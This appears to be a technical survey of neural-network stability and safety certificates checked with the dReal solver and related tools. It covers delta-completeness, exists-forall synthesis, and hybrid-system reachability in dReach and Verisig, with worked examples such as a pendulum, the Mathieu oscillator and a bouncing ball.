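The quadratic step worked with c = 0.29. Adding a third layer of ten neurons raised the verification time from half a minute to nearly seven hours. Tripling the width raised it much less, although the wider network has four times as many parameters as the deeper one. Verification took even longer for networks trained on simulations alone, up to 14 hours for the three-layer network.

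In theory, sublevel sets of W close to 1 fill almost the whole domain of attraction, but dReal verified these networks only up to levels between 0.77 and 0.90. A longer paper, *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023), attributes such gaps to approximation errors and to a compromise in network size, since smaller networks are quicker to verify but fit the solution less well.

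### Exact conditions at the equilibrium

The problem at the equilibrium also disappears if the solver can decide the conditions exactly. Abate and colleagues use polynomial activations and the SMT solver Z3, which is exact for polynomials and can therefore handle the constraint x ≠ 0. Their networks have no biases, so V(0) is exactly zero, and with the activation z² the gradient is zero there too. An unsat answer then proves asymptotic stability, and every counterexample actually violates the conditions.

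They compared their polynomial networks with Chang and colleagues' Neural Lyapunov Control on four polynomial systems, checking only states whose coordinates are all nonnegative. Neural Lyapunov Control found certificates between radii 0.1 and 1 in 5 to 54 seconds and timed out on larger domains. The polynomial networks reached radii of 100 to 1,000 in 0.3 to 33 seconds. One of the four systems contains the equation ż = −z − 1.5y, so a trajectory with z = 0 and y > 0 immediately leaves the region the solver checked, and the check alone doesn't prove convergence for that system.

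This works only if the system and the network are both polynomial. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* illustrates the limitation with a pendulum. Replacing the sine with the angle makes the system linear, and its stability can then be proved exactly, with or without friction. The proof for the nonlinear pendulum needs arithmetic with trigonometric functions. dReal would fail on the frictionless case even far from the equilibrium. V is then an energy that never changes, so V̇ = 0, and stability requires only V̇ ≤ 0. The weakened negation, V̇ > −δ, holds at every state, so excluding a ball around the equilibrium would not help.

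Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, use leaky ReLU networks, whose graphs consist of linear pieces, for the controller, the Lyapunov function and a discrete-time model of the system. The Lyapunov function is

V(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + |R(x − x*)|₁,

where φ is a network, x* the equilibrium and R a matrix of full column rank. The subtraction makes V(x*) exactly zero. The last term, a sum of absolute values, gives V a sharp point at x*, because a piecewise linear φ alone would usually slope downwards in some direction there.

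A mixed-integer program then finds the largest violation in the domain. If this maximum is zero, attained at x*, the conditions hold throughout the domain. The formulation needs no excluded ball. But standard mixed-integer solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so a user has to accept a maximum of, say, 10⁻⁹ as zero. Dai and colleagues applied the method to a pendulum and to 2D and 3D quadrotors. The proof covers the network model of each system rather than the original equations.

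### Barrier certificates have margins

Barrier certificates are easier to check than Lyapunov functions because their conditions do not involve the equilibrium. If the sets involved are closed and bounded and the barrier function B is strictly negative on the initial states, all three conditions hold with positive margins.

For ẋ = x − 2 tanh(x), the first section used B(x) = x² − 2.25, with initial states in [−1, 1] and unsafe states where |x| ≥ 1.8. B is at most −1.25 on the first set and at least 0.99 on the second. To check the decrease condition, dReal searches for a state with B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) ≥ 0. The weakened query requires only |B(x)| ≤ δ and Ḃ(x) ≥ −δ, so it covers a band around the surface B(x) = 0. It has no solution until δ reaches about 0.60, which is 600 times the default tolerance.

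A network trained to separate two sets that nearly touch may have much smaller margins. An ε-barrier function makes the gap explicit by requiring B(x) ≤ −ε on the initial states and Ḃ(x) ≤ −γ wherever B(x) = −ε, for some γ > 0. Trajectories then cannot cross the inner surface B = −ε, and the layer between it and B = 0 is a buffer. In the example, ε = 0.5 works because Ḃ is about −1.09 at the inner surface.

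A second version allows trajectories to cross the inner surface for a limited time T, as long as they never reach B = 0 and are back inside by a definite margin at time T. This version can prove safety with functions whose sublevel sets are not invariant. However, dReal must bound the solutions of the differential equation over the whole interval from 0 to T, not just the rate Ḃ at single states.

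If the controller is not fixed, *BarrierBench* (2025) requires that, at each relevant state, some control input satisfies the conditions, which adds a quantifier to the query. Safety is also harder to prove when a controller changes its input at discrete moments, because the proof for one step has to connect to the proof for the next. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) studies notions of robust safety that allow proofs to be connected this way. It proves that a logic for such systems can establish safety from a given loop invariant (a property that every step preserves) whenever a single step is robustly safe.

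### What spurious counterexamples do to training

Spurious counterexamples cannot make the loop accept a wrong V, but they can prevent it from finishing. At a spurious counterexample, V is positive and V̇ is negative, so both terms of the loss are zero and the new sample has no effect on the weights. For V = x² with |x| < 0.05 excluded and δ = 0.01, dReal may return x = 0.05, where V is 0.0025, less than δ. The loss is zero there and at every other state in the domain, so V stays the same and dReal may return the same state again. The only remedies are to lower δ, exclude a larger ball or change the loss.

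Abate and colleagues use a loss that could help here. It penalises every sample unless V is at least 0.01 and V̇ is at most −0.01, and it still rewards larger margins beyond that. With dReal, an offset larger than δ would make the loss penalise each spurious counterexample until V and V̇ clear the offset there, at which point the state no longer satisfies the weakened query. The offset must stay below the magnitudes that V and V̇ can reach at the edge of the excluded ball, or training cannot meet the target.

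Real counterexamples don't guarantee that the loop stops either. Abate and colleagues observe that adding only one or two at a time often produces a long series of counterexamples close together, so they also add 20 random states near each one. They still limit the loop to 100 iterations because it may never stop. Their example with a circle of radius 100 needed only two counterexamples. At radius 500, the loop timed out with two neurons but succeeded in 12 seconds with 50. A failure can therefore mean that the network is too small, which more training will not fix.

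### Later tools

The method for polynomial networks became a tool called FOSSIL, which lets the user choose Z3 or dReal as the verifier. Tanh networks need dReal, since Z3's exact procedure covers only polynomials. Fossil 2.0 added other types of certificates and controller synthesis. Liu's group released LyZNet, a Python tool that trains networks with Zubov's equation and verifies them with dReal. Kong and colleagues put the search for a certificate and its check into one exists-forall formula instead of looping between separate programs.

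In some of the latest work, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) and Wei and colleagues (2026) built their own verifiers and ran dReal only for comparison, mainly because dReal was too slow for their networks. Even with a faster verifier, the equilibrium remains a special case. Wei and colleagues exclude a small ball around it from the region where they check the conditions, as Chang and colleagues did.

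## Searching for a certificate and checking it in one exists-forall formula

Searching for a single counterexample is enough only when a network's weights are fixed. If the weights w are also unknown, the solver must decide whether some w satisfies a condition for every input x. Negating this statement only swaps the two quantifiers, so both remain. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) notes that quantifiers generally make a formula harder to solve.

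The search for a Lyapunov function has the same form. Ahmed (2020), in *Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers*, asks whether a function exists that meets the conditions for all initial states. No solver can go through all functions, so the user chooses a template, such as a quadratic polynomial, and searches for its coefficients p. *Descriptive Control Theory* writes the result as

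∃p ∀x: V(p, x) ≥ 0 and V(p, 0) = 0 and ∇V(p, x)·f(x) ≤ 0.

The function V = 0 satisfies this formula, so a practical query needs stricter conditions. Binary search could find a single parameter, but several parameters require a solver for exists-forall formulas. dReal could not handle these formulas in 2014, and Kong and colleagues added a method for them in 2018.

### Why guessing and checking may never end

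For N(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2), a simple exists-forall problem is to find a p in [0, 1] such that N(x) ≤ p for every x in [0, 2]. Every p from about 0.30028 to 1 is a solution.

The usual approach is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which the learner and falsifier for neural Lyapunov functions also use. One program proposes a p that fits all the counterexamples so far, and another looks for a new counterexample, an x where N(x) > p. Suppose the first program always proposes the smallest p that fits. The counterexample x = 0.5 raises p to 0.217, and x = 0.8 raises it to 0.284. If each new counterexample halves the distance to the peak at x ≈ 1.061, p approaches 0.30028 without reaching it, and the loop runs forever.

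CEGIS always terminates on a finite set of candidates because it eventually tries them all. Kong and colleagues point out that this argument fails for real numbers, and that numerical errors also make it hard to avoid proposing nearly the same candidate again.

### Turning "for all" into a contractor

Their algorithm keeps a box P of parameter values and never proposes a single candidate. It first splits the formula into clauses of the form

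for all x in X: f₁(p, x) ≥ 0 or … or fₖ(p, x) ≥ 0.

Each clause becomes a contractor that shrinks P as follows:

1. Search for a p in P and an x in X with fᵢ(p, x) ≤ −ε for every i, using a tolerance δ′.
2. If the answer is unsat, return P.
3. Otherwise, take the state b from the answer. For each i, contract P with the constraint fᵢ(p, b) ≥ 0 to get a box Pᵢ.
4. Replace P with the smallest box that contains all the Pᵢ, and start again unless P has stopped changing.

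Once b is fixed, fᵢ(p, b) ≥ 0 is an ordinary constraint on p, so dReal can use its existing contractors. No solution is lost, because a p that works for every state also works for b. Step 4 keeps all the Pᵢ because only one of the constraints has to hold.

A talk by Kong and colleagues illustrates this with the problem of finding p in [−5, 5] such that p² + x² ≤ 25 for all x in [−4, 4]. Suppose the inner search finds the counterexample x = 3 for p = −4.5. With x = 3, the constraint becomes p² ≤ 16, which trims P to [−4, 4]. A later counterexample, x = 4, trims P to [−3, 3], which is exactly the set of solutions. Each counterexample removes every p that fails at that x, including values the search never tried.

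These contractors run inside the usual branch-and-prune search, which splits P when contraction stalls, so the outer search calls dReal's solver again for each counterexample. The algorithm uses each counterexample to shrink the box but doesn't save it, so it may have to find the same state again after a split.

### Why the inner search needs two tolerances

The inner search is itself only δ-complete, so it can return spurious counterexamples. Kong and colleagues control this error with the strengthening ε, as they do for a single query. The inner search's two possible answers determine the required relative sizes of ε, δ′ and the user's tolerance δ.

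If the inner answer is δ′-sat, some p and state b satisfy fᵢ(p, b) ≤ −ε + δ′ for every i. When δ′ < ε, the right side is negative, so this is a true counterexample.

If the inner answer is unsat, then for every p in P and every x in X, some fᵢ(p, x) is greater than −ε. The outer search may now report δ-sat, which promises only that some fᵢ(p, x) is at least −δ. This follows if ε < δ. Together, the conditions are

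0 < δ′ < ε < δ.

Without strengthening, the search for a bound on N can fail. Suppose δ = 0.001 and the outer search has reached a tiny box around p = 0.2, which is too low by 0.1. The inner search looks for an x with N(x) > 0.2 and returns x = 0.447, where N is about 0.1996. This is within its tolerance, but the resulting constraint p ≥ 0.1996 removes nothing from the box. The contractor stops because the box hasn't changed, and the outer search may then accept the box and report δ-sat, giving an upper bound that is wrong by 100 times δ.

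Setting ε above δ causes a smaller error. With ε = 0.01, the inner search may find no counterexample for p = 0.291, so the outer search can accept this value even though the weakened formula requires p ≥ 0.29928.

Kong and colleagues set ε = 0.99δ and δ′ = 0.98δ in their experiments, so a true counterexample may violate the condition by only ε − δ′ = 0.01δ. Their correctness proof bounds the constraint only at the counterexample b, but the weakened formula has to hold at every state. We can complete the proof by splitting P until the computed interval for each fᵢ(p, b) is narrower than ε − δ′. Each interval contains a value of at most −(ε − δ′), so it is entirely negative, and evaluating the constraints at b empties the box. A box this small therefore remains only if the inner search returned unsat.

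### Sharper counterexamples and global optimisation

The inner search stops at the first violation it finds, but a larger violation usually removes more of the parameter box. Kong and colleagues therefore start a local optimiser at each counterexample to look for a larger violation. In the talk's example, the optimiser would move x from 3 to 4 and trim P to [−3, 3] in one step. For N, it would move x = 0.5 to the peak and raise the lower end of P to 0.30028 instead of 0.217. Each run lasts at most a millisecond.

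They tested the effect on 24 optimisation problems with δ = 0.0001. Minimising a function f means finding an x such that f(x) ≤ f(y) for all y, so each problem is an exists-forall formula. Five of the problems also constrain x and y. The table lists a selection of the problems, with the minimum that dReal found for each using local optimisation.

| Problem | Listed minimum | Found | Time without local optimisation | Time with it |
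|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth | 0 | 0.00000 | 0.50 s | 0.002 s |
| Ackley, 2 variables | 0 | 0.00000 | 0.058 s | 0.005 s |
| Ackley, 4 variables | 0 | 0.00000 | 8.2 s | 0.19 s |
| Ripple 1 | −2.2 | −2.20000 | 0.006 s | 0.007 s |
| Holder Table 2 | −19.20850 | −19.20845 | 53 s | 42 s |
| EggHolder | −959.64070 | −959.64031 | 0.045 s | 0.021 s |
| Simionescu | −0.07262 | −0.07200 | 0.006 s | 0.005 s |

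Local optimisation made dReal faster on 21 of the 24 problems. It can't replace the global search, since the Ripple 1 problem has 252,004 local minima. On the Ackley problems, going from two variables to four multiplied the solving time by about 140 without local optimisation and by about 40 with it.

The last two results in the table differ from their listed minima by more than δ. For Simionescu, the listed value appears to be wrong. The problem minimises x₁x₂/10 over a flower-shaped region whose points are at most 1.2 from the origin, so x₁x₂ is at least −0.72 and the minimum is −0.072, as dReal found.

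For EggHolder, the tolerance probably explains the difference. The minimum lies on the edge of the search square, at x₁ = 512, where the function falls at a rate of about 3.4. If the square's bounds are encoded as ordinary constraints, the strengthened inner query excludes all points within ε of the edge. This raises the smallest value it can find by about 0.0003, which is most of the error.

### When delta-sat is the safety claim

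A search for a certificate succeeds when the solver returns δ-sat, whereas the verification queries in the earlier sections succeeded when it returned unsat. A δ-sat answer shows only that some parameters in the box satisfy the weakened formula. An unsat answer is still exact, but here it proves that no parameters in the box meet the conditions.

With δ = 0.001, for example, dReal may return p = 0.2995 as an upper bound for N, although N reaches 0.30028. Similarly, a Lyapunov function found this way might increase slightly along some trajectories.

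Kong and colleagues searched for Lyapunov functions for two systems, both with δ = 0.05. The programs are public, and Kong (2018), in *Artifact evaluation*, gives an expected running time of at most a minute for each. One system is a damped pendulum with angle x₁ and angular speed x₂:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −sin(x₁) − x₂.

The template is a quadratic polynomial with three coefficients between 0.1 and 100. The formula requires 50V > 0.5 and 50V̇ < −0.5 at every state between 0.1 and 1 from the equilibrium. After 44 seconds, dReal returned

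V = 35.6870x₁² + 40.6843x₁x₂ + 84.3906x₂².

The printed formula has x₂ in one place where V̇ has x₂². The returned function would violate the formula as printed, so the program presumably used the correct formula.

The formula requires margins of 0.5, which is ten times δ. Even the weakened formula requires 50V ≥ 0.45 and 50V̇ ≤ −0.45, so V is positive and decreasing wherever these conditions apply.

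However, the tolerance also changes where the conditions apply. The formula requires each state either to meet the conditions or to lie outside the region, with x₁² + x₂² < 0.01 or x₁² + x₂² > 1. Weakening turns these exemptions into x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.06 and x₁² + x₂² ≥ 0.95. The δ-sat answer thus guarantees the conditions only at distances between about 0.245 and 0.975 from the origin, and the excluded ball is nearly two and a half times as wide as the user specified.

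The returned function is better than this guarantee. If we write sin(x₁) as s·x₁, then s lies between 0.841 and 1 for |x₁| ≤ 1, and

V̇ = −40.68s·x₁² + (30.69 − 168.78s)·x₁x₂ − 128.10x₂².

This is negative for every nonzero state if (168.78s − 30.69)² < 20,846s. The left side is 19,069 at s = 1 and about 12,395 at s = 0.841, below the right side in both cases. The inequality also holds between these values because the left side minus the right side is a convex function of s. V therefore decreases everywhere in the unit disc except at the equilibrium, including in the part that the formula left out.

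### The Mathieu function checked by hand

The other system is a damped Mathieu oscillator, whose stiffness changes with time:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ − (2 + sin t)·x₁.

The query covers the same distances from the equilibrium and times t from 0.1 to 1. Here the printed formula demands only V > 0 and V̇ < 0, with no margin. Its weakening accepts functions for which 50V̇ is as high as 0.05, so δ-sat by itself doesn't prove that V decreases anywhere. The search took 27 seconds and returned

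V = 90.2849x₁² + 54.6950x₁x₂ + 50.5376x₂².

Kong and colleagues do not report a separate check of this function, but it takes only a short calculation. With k = 2 + sin t, the derivative is

V̇ = −54.70k·x₁² + (125.87 − 101.08k)·x₁x₂ − 46.38x₂².

It is negative for every nonzero state exactly when (101.08k − 125.87)² is less than 4 · 54.70 · 46.38 · k, or about 10,147k.

| t | k | (101.08k − 125.87)² | 10,147k | V̇ negative at every nonzero state? |
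|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.100 | 7,459 | 21,307 | yes |
| 1 | 2.841 | 26,027 | 28,833 | yes |
| π/2 | 3 | 31,453 | 30,441 | no |

The condition holds at both ends of the queried range and, by convexity again, at all times in between. The function therefore satisfies the original formula exactly, even though the δ-sat answer did not guarantee this.

Soon afterwards, from t ≈ 1.29 to t ≈ 1.85, V increases at some states. At t = π/2, for example, V̇ is about 0.82 at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = −0.8. V therefore does not prove that the oscillator is stable over a full 2π period of sin t.

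This failure comes from the range of times in the query, not from δ. The function V = 2x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² proves that the oscillator is stable. Its derivative is −k·x₁² + (3 − 2k)·x₁x₂ − x₂², which is negative at every nonzero state for k between about 0.68 and 3.32, and k stays between 1 and 3. The coefficients of 48V are 96, 48 and 48, all within the range of 45 to 98 that Kong and colleagues searched. A query covering all values of sin t would therefore have had a solution in the same box.

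### Getting an exact certificate

One remedy is to require a margin m greater than δ in every condition, as the pendulum formula does for V and V̇. A δ-sat answer then proves that the conditions hold with a margin of at least m − δ. However, an unsat answer then rules out only certificates with the full margin m.

The region needs a similar allowance, so to cover all distances from 0.1 to 1, the query has to include some below 0.1 and some above 1. With δ = 0.05 this is impossible at the inner edge, because the lower bound on x₁² + x₂² would be 0.01 − 0.05, which is negative. The user has to lower δ or multiply the region's constraints by a large number.

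The other remedy is to fix the coefficients that dReal returns and run a second query for a state that violates the original conditions. An unsat result then means that no such state exists. The tolerance makes this check stricter, because weakening the formula enlarges the set of states that count as violations. For the Mathieu function on the queried range, V̇ is at most about −0.035, so dReal must return unsat with its default δ of 0.001.

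The second query resembles an older method by James Kapinski and colleagues, which the talk by Kong and colleagues reproduces. That method finds candidates from simulations and leaves only the check to a solver. For the same pendulum, it took 74 seconds to find

V = 100x₁² + 48x₁x₂ + 92x₂²,

and Mathematica then took about 8 seconds to prove that no violation exists. This V decreases at a rate of at least about 40 times the squared distance from the equilibrium, compared with 2.7 times for the function from the exists-forall search. An exists-forall solver accepts the first parameters that meet the conditions and has no reason to look for a larger margin unless the formula demands one.

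### Why network weights are out of reach

Nobody appears to have trained a neural certificate's weights with dReal's exists-forall search. The published experiments solve for three unknown coefficients. Researchers who treat weights as solver variables have usually required correct outputs on a finite set of examples, which needs no "for all". *Reducing Neural Network Parameter Initialization Into an SMT Problem* (2020) adds one constraint per training example, and *Incorrect by Construction* (2020) fine-tunes networks for finite sets of examples, so neither approach guarantees anything about other inputs.

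In the 2020 work on initialisation, setting all weights to zero could satisfy the formula if the inequalities were not strict, so the formula needed extra constraints to rule this out. Tolerances make this problem worse because weakening makes every inequality non-strict. Without margins, the function V = 0 therefore satisfies the weakened Lyapunov conditions for every δ. In the Mathieu search, the lower limit of 45 on each coefficient ruled out V = 0.

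The main obstacle is the number of parameters. The smallest network that Liu and colleagues verified for the Van der Pol oscillator has 151. Splitting each parameter's interval once would give 2¹⁵¹ boxes, or about 3 × 10⁴⁵. With luck, a search might need to examine only a few of them, but contraction does little to narrow the search. A counterexample state gives one constraint on all the weights together, so almost any value of a single weight remains possible while the other weights can still vary widely.

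Symmetry makes an unsat answer harder to reach. In a tanh network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, reordering the neurons or flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Each set of weights therefore has up to 10! · 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent copies, and the solver has to rule out every copy inside the box unless extra constraints remove it.

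Gradient descent avoids this problem because it only has to find one good set of weights, without excluding the rest. An exists-forall search could still be useful for adjusting a few output weights of a trained network with the hidden layers fixed. V and V̇ are linear in those output weights, so each counterexample gives a linear constraint on the weights.

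## Hybrid systems and dReach

dReach, a program built on dReal, analyzes hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. It searches for a trajectory that becomes unsafe within a limited time. Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates can establish properties for all future time, but users must first find a suitable one.

### A bouncing ball

A hybrid system has finitely many modes. Each mode has a differential equation, called its flow, and an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode. A jump takes the system from one mode to another. Its guard is the condition that allows the jump, and its reset sets the new values of the variables. The system may stay in a mode when a guard holds, but it must jump before the mode's invariant fails.

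Zufferey uses a ball with height x and velocity v, dropped from x = 10.

| Mode | Flow | Invariant | Guard | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, falling | ẋ = v, v̇ = −9.8 | x ≥ 0, v ≤ 0 | x = 0 | go to mode 2, v becomes −v |
| 2, rising | ẋ = v, v̇ = −9.8 | x ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 | v = 0 | go to mode 1, no change |

Bounded reachability is the problem of deciding whether the system can reach an unsafe state within k jumps, with a limit on the time between jumps. Suppose a state is unsafe if the ball is rising through x = 1 at a velocity of at least 1. The ball can't reach such a state without a jump, because it starts in mode 1. With one jump, it lands at a speed of 14 and then rises through x = 1 at about 13.3, which is unsafe.

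Bounded reachability is undecidable even for simple classes of hybrid systems. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* proves that the problem becomes decidable with a tolerance δ, though this relaxed version is PSPACE-complete when the flows are differential equations.

### Unrolling the system into a formula

The formula has separate variables for the start and end of every step. Let S(t, x, v) be the state that the ball reaches from (x, v) after flowing for time t. For one jump, the formula is

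x₀ = 10 and v₀ = 0 and (x₀′, v₀′) = S(t₀, x₀, v₀)

and x₀′ = 0 and x₁ = x₀′ and v₁ = −v₀′

and (x₁′, v₁′) = S(t₁, x₁, v₁) and x₁′ = 1 and v₁′ ≥ 1.

The invariants add conditions of the form "for all t between 0 and t₀". The ball's S has a simple formula, but dReal doesn't need one, as long as it can enclose the solutions of the differential equation in intervals.

Kong, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *dReach*, describe how the tool generates such formulas from a short description of the system and passes them to dReal. By default, it allows up to three jumps. It has two possible answers:

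- safe: the system can't reach an unsafe state within the given bounds.
- δ-unsafe: a trajectory reaches the unsafe region after every condition has been relaxed by δ, including those on the starting states, the flows and the jumps.

In *ProbReach*, Shmarov and Zuliani (2014) use the same relaxation to compute the probability that a system with random starting conditions becomes unsafe. They accept the false alarms the relaxation causes in exchange for decidability.

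The slack accumulates from step to step, as it does from layer to layer in a network. An extra δ of speed at the ground raises the ball's next peak by 14δ/9.8, or about 1.4δ. With all the flows and jumps relaxed, each bounce can raise the peak by about 6.9δ. The real ball never rises above 10, but if the unsafe region is x ≥ 10.05 and δ is 0.001, δ-unsafe becomes a correct answer from the eighth bounce onwards, after 15 jumps.

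A "safe" answer also depends on the range the user declares for each variable, because the formula excludes trajectories that leave these ranges. The example file in the paper by Kong and colleagues describes a ball with air resistance, but the drag terms have the wrong signs, so the air speeds the ball up. The ball is dropped from a height of at least 5 and would land at a speed of 44 or more, but the file limits the speed to 18, so no trajectory in the formula reaches the ground. dReach would therefore have to return "safe" for any query about what happens after the first bounce.

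### Contracting boxes through a differential equation

*Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* treats a flow as a constraint between the starting state, the duration and the end state. Knowing intervals for two of these lets dReal narrow the third, which gives three contractors:

- The forward contractor encloses all end states that the starting states can reach.
- The backward contractor follows the flow in reverse from the end states and narrows the starting states.
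- The time contractor cuts the duration into short slices and removes those in which the system can't be in any of the permitted end states.

Suppose the ball starts at rest at a height between 5 and 15, and other constraints limit its landing speed to between 13.8 and 14.2. The time contractor can narrow the duration of the fall to about 1.41 to 1.45. The backward contractor can then narrow the starting height to about 9.7 to 10.3. dReal applies the three contractors repeatedly until the box stops changing.

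The enclosures come from CAPD's validated integration, which computes intervals guaranteed to contain the exact solution. Using only bounds on the derivative takes less computation. If ẋ stays between l and u for a time t, then x changes by an amount between lt and ut. dReal can use this bound for preliminary pruning, which works especially well when an invariant already limits the state.

The paper also repairs the gap in the 2012 completeness proof by requiring the output of an interval extension to be at most c times as wide as the box, for some constant c, or at most δ wide. According to the acknowledgements, Andreas Eggers and Martin Fränzle pointed out the technical difficulties behind this change. The constant can be very large for differential equations. With ẋ = x, for example, the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of about 22,000 in 10 units of time.

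### Results on heart, cancer and quadcopter models

The following results from *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* include its largest formula.

| Model | Jumps | Equations | Variables | δ | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 7 | 40 | 88 | 0.001 | δ-sat | 699 s |
| Atrial fibrillation | 23 | 120 | 246 | 0.001 | δ-sat | 4,528 s |
| Atrial fibrillation | 55 | 280 | 616 | 0.001 | δ-sat | 19,990 s |
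| Prostate cancer treatment | 2 | 15 | 36 | 0.002 | δ-sat | 363 s |
| Electronic oscillator | 11 | 72 | 168 | 0.01 | unsat | 7.8 s |
| Bouncing ball with drag | 40 | 82 | 246 | 0.001 | unsat | 0.3 s |

The largest formula's 280 equations consist of five equations for each of 56 steps, so dReal never had to integrate a system of 280 coupled equations. The time increased by a factor of about 29 as the number of jumps rose from 7 to 55, which is faster than linear growth but far from exponential.

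The heart model describes atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. dReal found a trajectory with 23 jumps that lasts 1,500 time units. The paper reports that simulation data confirm this trajectory, which the δ-sat answer alone could not do.

A year later, *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* reported a time of 135 seconds for the heart model with 23 jumps, on the same type of computer but with a somewhat different formula. It also added a quadcopter model with 68 equations and 161 variables. dReach found a δ-sat trajectory for this model in 14 seconds and proved a variant unsat in 3 seconds.

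In both papers, every run that took more than nine seconds ended in δ-sat. The benchmarks are therefore better evidence that dReach can find trajectories in large formulas than that it can prove difficult systems safe.

The formula can also grow with the number of interacting parts in a system, since n parts with two modes each have 2ⁿ combinations of modes. Bae, Kong and Gao (2015), in *SMT Encoding of Hybrid Systems in dReal*, introduced an encoding that describes each part separately, so the formula grows with 2n instead. With this encoding and a new solving algorithm, the time for two connected water tanks and a bound of k = 3 fell from 22,688 seconds to 8. Much of this gain probably comes from the algorithm, since 2ⁿ and 2n are both 4 for two tanks.

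### Putting a neural controller in the loop

The heart model already contains a sigmoid in its flow:

ds/dt = g/(1 + e^(−2k(u − c))) − g·s.

A neural controller that acts continuously appears in the flow equation, as in ẋ = x − 2 tanh(x). Most digital controllers read the state at fixed intervals. A jump then sets the control input to the network's output, and the input stays constant until the next jump. If the network selects one of a few actions, it appears in the guards.

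The formula needs a separate copy of the network for every control period. A controller that runs ten times a second for ten seconds needs about 100 copies, which gives about 3,200 neuron equations if the network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The largest formula in the 2013 benchmarks had 616 variables.

The enclosures can also widen with every period. Suppose the controller of ẋ = x + u sets u = −2 tanh(x) every 0.1 seconds. The state after each period is then

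xᵢ₊₁ = 1.105xᵢ − 0.210 tanh(xᵢ).

As in the earlier barrier example, the system starts in [−1, 1] and states with |x| ≥ 1.8 are unsafe. The true range shrinks to about [−0.83, 0.83] after three periods. Because of the dependency problem, interval evaluation gives bounds of ±1.27, ±1.58 and then ±1.94, the last of which overlaps the unsafe region.

Backward contraction solves this example. Suppose x is at least 1.8 at the end of a period. The control input lies between −2 and 2, so x was at least 1.43 at the start. Then tanh(x) was at least 0.89, which raises this lower bound to about 1.79, and further passes raise it to about 1.80. The bound never falls below 1.8 as the contraction moves back through earlier periods, which contradicts the initial condition that x lies in [−1, 1] at any depth. The same argument works for x ≤ −1.8.

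This is harder with several state variables. The unsafe region often restricts only some of them, such as a vehicle's position but not its speed, so the backward contraction starts from a wide box.

dReach's integrator, CAPD, can also fail. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* gives a polynomial system with only three variables on which CAPD's enclosures grow very large and dReach doesn't finish in reasonable time. Flow*, a tool that computes enclosures of all reachable states, handles the same system efficiently.

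### Verisig turns the network into differential equations

Flow* represents states by Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an error interval. In the sampled example, a Taylor model near zero can replace tanh(x) with x plus a small error. The terms 1.105x and −0.210x then combine to 0.895x, and the enclosure shrinks as the true range does.

*Verisig* uses Flow* for neural controllers by rewriting sigmoid and tanh networks as hybrid systems. For a fixed number z, the function g(t) = tanh(tz) satisfies

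ġ = z(1 − g²), with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = tanh(z).

Integrating this equation over one unit of time therefore computes a tanh neuron. For a sigmoid neuron, the equation is ġ = z·g(1 − g) and g starts at 1/2.

The two-neuron network N(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x/2) needs two such equations, ġ₁ = x(1 − g₁²) and ġ₂ = (x/2)(1 − g₂²). At t = 1, a jump computes the output g₁ − g₂. Deeper networks have one mode for each hidden layer, and the jumps between them compute the next weighted sums. All the flows are polynomial, so no exponentials remain. The time t is artificial, so the physical system's state must stay constant while the network's equations run.

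One experiment used Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain the momentum to climb another. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons. The property to verify was that the car earns a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. The researchers split this range into 13 intervals because the network behaves very differently from different positions. Flow* proved the property on 12 of them, in 8 to 24 minutes each. The proof failed on [−0.6, −0.59], and a simulation from −0.6 earned only 88, so the property does not hold on that interval.

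The other experiment concerned a quadrotor with six state variables and a tanh controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Flow* proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path for 30 control steps. The starting positions covered a square only 10 centimetres wide, which the researchers split into 16 smaller squares. The proofs took about 7.5 hours in total.

The researchers also tried dReach on their examples and found it less scalable than Flow*. The context implies that dReach could not handle more than a few dozen variables, although the paper's sentence about this limit seems to be missing a "not". Flow* handled several hundred variables but doesn't offer dReach's guarantee of δ-completeness. In tests on networks alone, Flow*'s running time grew linearly with the number of layers.

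### Proofs without a time limit

Work on this approach continued after 2018. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) cites a successor called Verisig 2.0 and annual reports from 2019 to 2021 that compare tools for systems with neural controllers.

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) write in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that automated tools for such loops usually give guarantees only for bounded times, and that the tools' performance degrades rapidly as the system or the time horizon grows. They instead find a condition on the network that implies the whole system is safe. A network verifier checks the condition, and a person proves the implication in an interactive theorem prover, which checks the proof.

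Their main example is a car in a crosswind. In each time step, the wind w changes by at most 1 and the car's position p changes by its velocity plus the new wind. The sensor reading s differs from p by at most 0.25. The network N then adds a correction to the velocity, based on the current reading s and the previous reading s′. It has to satisfy

|N(s, s′) + 2s − s′| < 1.25 whenever |s| ≤ 3.25 and |s′| ≤ 3.25.

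Substituting the equations of motion into each other shows that the next position is the sum of four terms:

- the change in the wind, at most 1 in size,
- minus twice the current sensor error, at most 0.5,
- the previous sensor error, at most 0.25,
- the expression N(s, s′) + 2s − s′, less than 1.25.

The car therefore stays less than 3 from the centre of the road. Its next reading has magnitude below 3.25, so the condition on the network applies again in the next step. If the car starts at rest in the centre with no wind, this argument covers all future time.

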